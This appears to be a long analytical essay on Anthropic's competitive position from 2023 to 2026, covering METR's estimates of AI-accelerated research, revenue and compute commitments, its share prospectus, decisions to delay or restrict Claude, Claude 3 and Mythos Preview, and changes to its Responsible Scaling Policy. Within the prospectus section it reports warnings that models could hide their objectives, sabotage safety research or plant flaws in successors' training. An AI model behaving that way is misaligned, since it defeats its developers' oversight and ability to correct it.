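Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the public version of a company document described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might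 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The speed-up matters to the forecast only if rivals don't get it too. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic was improving faster than other developers, but METR offers two less dramatic explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

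### A different answer from Google

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. The news site Decrypt reported that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

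The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November. Both accounts can be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because AI might then be contributing a great deal while only keeping progress steady. Something may also have changed during the autumn. The October report was based on measurements and the interview was not, so the report is the better guide to the months before it.

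The capabilities of public models point towards a faster loop in future. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models reached 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. A model that can work through a three-day task is a much more useful research assistant than one that gets stuck after an hour. But time horizons measure what models can do on their own, not how much they help a company, and more training compute would lengthen them even if AI did no research.

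Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code then, since its share was still in the low single digits in January 2025. Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and it found in another analysis that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. One good idea that came mostly from people could produce a speed-up about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, and rivals copied that idea within months.

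### Models the public cannot see

The index compares only models that outsiders have been able to test, and companies can have better ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview, the first of its "Mythos-class" models. In June it launched Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use. Anthropic may therefore already have been ahead for about two months while OpenAI led the public ranking.

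A model with restricted access is not always a stronger model. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The greater unknown is what each developer has that nobody outside has used. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks it knows things its rivals do not, and keeping them secret is one way a lead in time could grow.

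Some developers have started to publish more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss on 4 December, a month after OpenAI released its own. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. But as Kaplan notes, the measure leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could have a large advantage there that its loss doesn't show. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises regular figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its compute. Comparing leaders would require the same figures from OpenAI and Google.

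Scores near the maximum also make the leading models harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, according to the newsletter Latent Space. A better model could hardly score higher, so two leaders with similar scores may differ in ability. Models still have room to improve at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A company could therefore still build a large practical lead without gaining much on tests where scores are already near the maximum.

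### The later cycles have barely begun

Only one later cycle has taken place if the forecast is about the models of 2025, and none has if it is about those of 2026. As of December 2026, it is too early to call the forecast right, or to call it wrong about the closed group, though a newcomer or a Chinese developer taking first place would be enough to prove it wrong.

Anthropic does not appear to consider itself safe from its competitors yet. Mowshowitz reads its October 2026 filing as claiming that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", his shorthand for recursive self-improvement.

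The index should show fairly soon whether the loop is widening the gap between the leaders. Suppose everyone's old pace was 14 points a year, and Anthropic keeps improving at 1.9 times that pace while a rival stays at the old one. Anthropic would then gain about 27 points a year. If the two were level in November 2026, Anthropic would lead by about 13 points in November 2027, far more than the usual margins of error. If they are still trading first place by two or three points, either the speed-up was smaller than METR thought or both companies got it.

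## What has Anthropic said about its lead since 2023?

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that a temporary American lead over China in AI could become a durable one. Over the next two years, he made statements about Anthropic's own position to several audiences, beginning with its staff.

### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Wired reported that Amodei had told employees in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He still opposed letting authoritarian governments host large data centres for training AI, which he considered more dangerous than giving them a purely financial stake.

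Here Amodei used the frontier-presence argument to justify a compromise. He argued that Anthropic needed to keep up, and did not tell staff that it had to win. But the argument sets no obvious limit on such compromises. If rivals accept money from a source Anthropic would rather avoid, their spending raises the cost of staying at the frontier, which gives Anthropic a reason to accept the money too.

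Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, Amodei told the magazine it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. He added that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, since revenue appears in black on an income statement and a data centre appears in red. This was a much weaker claim than the forecast in the 2023 pitch deck, because a company can sell the most without having the best model.

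### An industry of three or four companies

In February 2026 Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast for an episode called *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When Patel asked how AI developers would ever make a profit, Amodei predicted that AI would have a few big providers rather than a monopoly. He expected about as many as in cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four".

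He said monopolies like Facebook's usually come from network effects, in which each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. In cloud computing and AI, he argued, the barrier is the cost of entry. A newcomer might have to invest $100 billion and learn to do everything the established companies already do well, only for its arrival to lower everyone's profit margins.

Amodei had in mind the Cournot equilibrium, a textbook model of a market with only a few sellers. Each company chooses how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. In the simplest version, all companies have the same costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The combined profit of *n* companies, as a share of what a monopolist would earn, is then

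4*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)²

Three companies together earn 75% of the monopoly profit, or 25% each. If a fourth enters, the total falls to 64%, and each company gets 16%. With ten companies, the total is 33%. Real AI companies have different costs and sell different products, but the model suits them in one respect, because they have to reserve much of their computing capacity in advance.

On this reasoning, an outsider may stay out even if it could build a model as good as anyone's, because a 16% share wouldn't repay the cost of getting in. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that outsiders would be unable to catch up, whereas by 2026 Amodei was arguing that catching up would be a bad investment. Both arguments imply a small group of leaders, but the prospect of a poor return does little to stop anyone who doesn't need a profit from AI itself. A government that wants its own model for security reasons, or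 a rich company that fears losing its main business, might still pay to enter.

Amodei also expected AI models to differ more from one another than cloud services do. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even at different kinds of coding. If so, a company can keep its customers even when a competitor has a better model overall, which makes it harder for any one company to take the whole market.

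### An advantage that "snowballs"

Earlier in the interview, Patel had said that if coding models made AI companies so much more productive, the company with the best one should pull away, yet the leaders were "just shifting around the podium every few months". Amodei replied that the effect had until recently been too small to notice. He guessed that coding models now sped up the work by 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and he expected this advantage to snowball. He also said that Anthropic could not fully prevent other AI companies from using its models internally, and that it worried about this because "we think we're ahead of the competitors".

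A company whose research speeds up by 20% gains a little over two months of progress on a rival in a year, but only if the rival gets no speed-up. The interview took place in one of the two years named in the deck. By the chief executive's own estimate, AI was then giving its owners a useful advantage, but one far too small to stop rivals from catching up.

He also described a way the loop might work against the leaders. If AI models learn to produce AI models on their own, that ability could spread through the economy until "there's no moat around anything at all", meaning nothing protects a business from competitors. He thought this would come long after AI had reached the level of human geniuses, and he was unsure what such a world would look like. In that scenario, automated AI research would make everyone a competitor, which is close to the opposite of the 2023 forecast that it would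 leave followers behind.

### How many chips can a company afford?

Amodei explained to Patel why Anthropic had not bought all the computing power it could get, as a company would if it believed it had one chance to join an uncatchable group. Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then about tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. (These appear to be annualised rates, or recent sales scaled up to a full year.) At that pace, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

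Patel objected that the extra compute would be worth having if a competitor was buying it. Amodei conceded "some gain" but doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Models improve roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling helps about as much as the last but costs twice as much. Amodei described Anthropic's compute purchases as comparable to those of the biggest companies, though somewhat smaller than some. He said they were enough for a strong year but not for another full tenfold increase.

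This is hard to reconcile with a belief that falling behind in 2026 would be permanent. Someone who believed that would accept a considerable risk of bankruptcy to avoid falling behind, although a bankrupt company would also lose its place at the frontier. Most likely, Amodei was determined to keep Anthropic in the leading group but would not risk the company's survival to come first.

Profits depended on the same guess. In one of Amodei's simplified examples, a company spends $1 billion on a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. But if the company also spends $10 billion on a successor that year, it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei thought the industry would become steadily profitable once training costs stopped growing so fast. Patel argued that a developer could never stop improving its models, because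 customers pay a premium only for a model that is better than the alternatives. Amodei disagreed, saying that a few companies with different products can all keep some profit. If Patel is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stay at the frontier permanently, separate from its safety research.

### What happened to revenue

Demand in 2026 grew faster than the tenfold a year that Amodei had refused to bet on. At that pace, sales would have risen from an annual rate of $10 billion at the start of the year to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter. Actual sales in that quarter came to an annual rate of $68 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the figures from an amended share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November. The first-quarter row below is calculated from the half-year totals.

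| Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic went back to losing money in the third quarter, even though revenue was more than twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. In February Amodei had described two mistakes a company can make, which are buying too much compute, which leaves plenty for research but causes a loss, and buying too little, which brings a profit but squeezes research. In the third quarter Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of extra compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. This kept more computers running, but the expense and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations helped turn a profit into a loss.

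Anthropic has since taken on far larger commitments. Its amended prospectus listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz had counted roughly $800 billion a few days earlier. The part owed to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. According to Rijo, the payments stretch over about two decades, so they aren't the bet that Amodei had called ruinous in February. But the total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. With those obligations, Anthropic has to keep selling models that people want, and it can't easily choose to shrink.

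### The 2026 share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, Form S-1, to sell shares to the public for the first time. The filing is the closest successor to the pitch deck of anything Anthropic has published since 2023, because in both it asked investors for a great deal of money and told them where AI was going.

If a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission, people who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Investors in a private round generally do have to prove that. American law also protects companies already on the stock market from lawsuits over many of their forecasts, but it doesn't protect forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to add warnings and remove boasts. If the prospectus doesn't include a prediction that nobody will catch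 the leaders, we can't infer much about whether anyone at Anthropic still believes it.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, which he also considers the core of its business plan. That is his summary, and companies usually describe such risks as possible rather than certain. Even in a softer form, though, on this reading Anthropic had gone from forecasting an uncatchable lead in 2023 to warning investors that it might itself be left behind.

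Anthropic has presented recursive self-improvement to the general public as a development that society should prepare for, whereas investors, if Mowshowitz is right, learned that the company's success depended on it. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of how the company develops its models. The last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?" and describes a future in which Claude could continuously improve Claude. Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, might come before most institutions were ready, and could increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

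The November amendment moved the date closer. According to Rijo, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. In February, Amodei had guessed at a speed-up of 15–20%. The change is probably real, and not just a result of addressing a different audience, because METR's assessment from the same autumn supports it. A sceptic might still note, as Salvaggio (2026) does in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that an "intelligence explosion" is one of the promises of the AI boom, and that METR's report, which Anthropic commissioned, came out shortly before an offering that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion.

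### Catastrophe as a risk to the business

The prospectus contains many warnings about danger, while the reported lines of the 2023 deck contain none. Nolan quotes a warning that Claude writes much of the company's code and increasingly does its research, "including our safety research". If the models' aims differed from the company's, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports another warning, that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

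Together with Mowshowitz's reading, this means shareholders are buying into a plan that may fail if AI does not take over AI research, while the same document contains warnings about what could go wrong if it does.

Some thought the warnings were too weak. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understated both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, which is much more alarming than saying the technology "could" pose such a risk.

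### Who would decide how to use a lead?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance profit against its public purpose, and the cover pages of its prospectus set out who decides how to do that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders get a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits.

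People who buy ordinary shares therefore can't force Anthropic to press an advantage or to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust is good at corporate governance but doesn't consider it a safety body.

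Experts think the duty to balance leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would still do so after a missed revenue target.

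Some of the promises Ortutay lists are more concrete. Anthropic will put at least 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of what they own. But these promises concern what happens to the money a lead brings in, not how far ahead the company should try to get.

### A change of mind or a change of audience?

Anthropic still needs ever more money, as it did in 2023. It sought up to $5 billion that year, and two years later Amodei wanted a share of the $100 billion or more he saw in the Gulf. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, sets out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, more than eleven times the 2023 target.

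Neither Amodei's message to staff nor his 2026 account of the industry includes the forecast that nobody could catch the leaders. He may have changed his mind. By February 2026 he had watched the leading companies overtake one another for three years, and he gave Patel a worked-out economic theory in which several of them survive. He gave it before anyone could know how the later training cycles would turn out, which suggests he no longer found the old forecast convincing.

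But Amodei had other reasons for restraint. "All my lawyers never want me to say the word 'monopoly'", he told Patel, and a company that publicly predicts its own lasting dominance invites attention from competition authorities. The 2023 forecast was meant for a few investors and became public only because someone leaked it. Anthropic has kept making private forecasts. Patel mentioned one, that the company would become profitable in 2028, and Amodei called it the best the company could do for investors under great uncertainty. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The decks from its later funding rounds would be the fairest comparison with the 2023 deck, but they are not public.

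## Has Anthropic held back models to avoid speeding up the race?

A company worried about speeding up a race can delay releasing a model or delay training it. If it delays the release, customers have no new reason to leave its rivals, and the rivals have nothing new to study or copy, but the company can still use the model for its own research. If it delays the training, even the company doesn't have the new capability.

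In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It said it also aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing how they worked. Neither statement limits what Anthropic may train. Its decisions about the first Claude, Claude 3 and Claude Mythos Preview show how it has handled releases.

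### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude "now that the gap between it and the public state of the art is ...". This implies that Claude had been better than anything the public could use in 2022, and that the company waited for others to catch up. Claude may not have been ahead of every private model, since Google also had an unreleased chatbot. Anthropic began selling Claude more widely on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model.

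Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 is the best evidence that it meant what it wrote. The delay let OpenAI introduce the world to chatbots and become a household name. Avoiding a race was not the only motive, since Amodei also had doubts about the model's safety. The benefit to the world was probably small, because ChatGPT started the rush at the end of that November, and releasing Claude in the summer would have started it only a few months sooner.

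Anthropic delayed the release but not the training. It was willing to let other companies release first while its own researchers worked with a model at or near the frontier. That satisfies the argument for being at the frontier, which does not require having customers.

### Claude 3 and a promise that people remembered

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. It said the models set industry benchmarks and that the largest, Claude 3 Opus, beat its peers on most common tests. It also promised frequent updates over the next few months. Some people who followed AI safety were angry because they believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier.

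The evidence for that promise is people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly left a conversation with Amodei believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". It is unclear when they spoke. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, namely that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only the second-best. Someone else reported that an Anthropic employee, who did not want to be quoted, called this understanding widespread in 2022. But at least one person closely involved in the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed had basically never heard of it until Claude 3 came out.

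No written version of the promise has surfaced. The 2023 essay expresses a wish and an intention to be thoughtful, and the RSP made safeguards a condition of building stronger models but did not forbid Anthropic from releasing the best one. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, reportedly thought the RSP was openly compatible with pushing the frontier. Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI safety, recalled some employees saying that staying behind the frontier might once have been a priority but had never been an explicit commitment. His account is also a recollection of private conversations.

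Several people remembered much the same thing, and it matches how Anthropic treated the first Claude, so Amodei probably did say something like it in 2022. Whether Claude 3 broke the promise depends on the word "meaningfully". A model somewhat better than GPT-4, which was a year old by then, might not count. That defense no longer applied by June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Epoch AI's index. The promise as Moskovitz remembered it also covered only launches, so Anthropic could have kept it while training the best model in the world, as long as it didn't release that model.

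Other observers thought it naive to expect a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment to keep such a promise for long. Even if they are right, that is little comfort to anyone who funded or joined Anthropic because of the promise.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release, arguing that a strong competitor to GPT-4 makes the race less attractive to investors. If OpenAI clearly had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in a huge market. If several companies have comparable products, investors don't know who will win, their money is split, and they can expect lower profits. Profits also fall with competition in the textbook model that Amodei later described to Patel, where two equal sellers together earn 89% of what a monopolist would, or about 44% each.

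But the speed of the race depends on the companies' total spending, and competition can raise that total even as it lowers profits, because each company has to keep training models to avoid falling behind. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have spent without a serious competitor, but investors were still willing to fund the companies, as Anthropic's own fundraising shows, and a shortage of money did not slow any of them down.

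As far as outsiders know, Anthropic did not delay training or releasing Claude 3. By then, it wanted its public models to be at least as good as OpenAI's.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

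Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains the decision. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill helps both defenders and attackers. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that its main safety policy, the RSP, had not required it to restrict the model.

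Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep a tool from criminals, not to avoid speeding up the race. It had been quiet about Claude in 2022, but in 2026 it published a long document advertising a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, which every competitor could read and try to match. But if Anthropic had kept the model secret, software makers would have had no warning.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
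|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | About 50 outside partners get access |
| 30 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, proves comparable in British government tests |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, goes on general sale |
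| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces access to Mythos 5.2 for verified security teams in the US public sector |

The public waited 63 days from the announcement for a model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. But Anthropic has not made the model's hacking ability generally available. It explained at the launch that when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5, the same model without those cyber safeguards, went only to selected partners. Even Anthropic's 30 November announcement, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find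 and fix hidden* (2026), covers only security teams whose identity has been checked. Measured by general access to the hacking ability, the restriction has lasted almost eight months.

Anthropic suspended both models in June because of a US government order, not out of restraint. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required it to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everybody. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

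### How soon rivals caught up

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company's network. On 30 April, Willison (2026) reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was comparable and noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Defenders with Mythos Preview therefore had at most about three weeks before a similar model was generally available. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, so the announcement can't have prompted its development.

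Mythos Preview may have kept a small advantage. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. On a separate set of shorter exercises, both models did so well that the results hardly distinguished them.

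OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had not yet reported results on this test for other companies' models, so the results do not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

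These results limit what one company can achieve by holding a model back. In its progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. It presented the restriction as a way to give defenders a head start, and never claimed it would stop such models from spreading.

### What defenders did with the time

In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, whose systems carry a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

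Anthropic also pointed the model at more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. These were the results for flaws rated high or critical by 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| High or critical after checking | 1,094 |
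| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model's reports usually identified real flaws but often overrated their severity. If the 62.4% confirmed as serious were representative of all 6,202 flaws the model rated that way, nearly 3,900 would be serious. Some of the 530 reported flaws went straight to maintainers who had asked for them unchecked, so the count relies on the model's own ratings for those.

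Maintainers had patched only 14% of the reported flaws. Anthropic noted that many reports were recent, that some patches probably went uncounted, and that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, but Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after Glasswing began. The head start was too short for open-source maintainers to fix most of what the model had found. The head start was more useful to large companies, which have paid staff to repair their own code.

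Anthropic brought in the 150 further organisations only a week before the public launch (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so they had hardly any exclusive access to the model. After the launch, though, they could keep using a version that helped with hacking tasks, which the public version did not.

### Was it publicity?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, summed up the Mythos episode as "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He recalled that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and several people behind that decision, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation did rise after the Mythos announcement, as Marcus noted, but its revenue also more than doubled that quarter, which would have excited investors anyway. Anthropic's 2023 essay argued for working on frontier models, so Marcus is wrong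 that the company once said it would not.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. He found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. Earlier, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) had pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

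By May, Schneier was largely right about GPT-5.5, but in early April AISI had not seen any other model do what Mythos Preview did. Anthropic also had a reasonable excuse for withholding details, since publishing an unpatched flaw tells attackers where to look, but without those details outsiders can't check the totals. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

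Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, yet the company planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. A company short of chips loses less by restricting an expensive model. Anthropic could sincerely fear hackers while also enjoying the attention and saving computing power.

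### Training went on

Anthropic kept training models while it restricted Mythos Preview. In April it was already developing the next generation of models for general sale, and in June it presented Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. The company reported only one delay to its own use of Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review, the first of its kind, to check that an early version would not damage internal systems. Staff then used the model for six weeks before any Glasswing partner was announced.

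Restricting a model in this way can even help a company get ahead, because its own researchers can use the model and its competitors cannot. Anthropic judged that AI had not caused the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. To avoid speeding up the race, a company would also have to limit its own use or training. The original RSP's promise to pause if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards was the closest the company had come to that.

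By 2026, Anthropic no longer wrote as if it wanted to follow other AI developers. When it launched Fable 5, it said its goal was to bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called the new models the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work.

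## Would Anthropic give up a lead to reduce risk?

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to the company's explanation, quoted in PC Gamer, this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

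If a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, the rule required Anthropic to stop, regardless of what rivals were doing or how far ahead it was. Taken literally, this committed the company to giving up any lead for as long as the safeguards took. According to Anthropic, as of February 2026 no developer had paused for safety while others continued, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the promise under pressure.

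### How rivals entered the policy

Anthropic removed the rule in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited a collective action problem, in which people who each act sensibly alone end up with a result none of them wants. The company argued that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on with poor safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Semafor reported that an executive put it more bluntly, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

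The new policy has one list of precautions that Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to work on ambitious security projects, record and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish risk reports that an outsider reviews. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not steal the models' weights, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to wait until it can make that argument itself.

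Which safeguards Anthropic adopts depends partly on its rivals. If it is confident that the other relevant developers are following the industry list, it aims to follow it too. If it had a clear lead, it would also adopt some of the stronger safeguards alone. If the race is close, as it was in 2026, and its rivals are less careful, Anthropic decides for itself whether the benefits of continuing justify the risks.

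In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic defined more exactly when it would treat AI research as automated. The two tests are whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, and whether progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. If compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubled progress would achieve two years of such gains in one, for a gain of 81-fold. In November the company warned investors that it might imminently meet this definition. Under its own plan, that would bring more security, monitoring and outside review, but no automatic stop.

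Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as an alternative to the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people make binding commitments because they expect to be tempted to break them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

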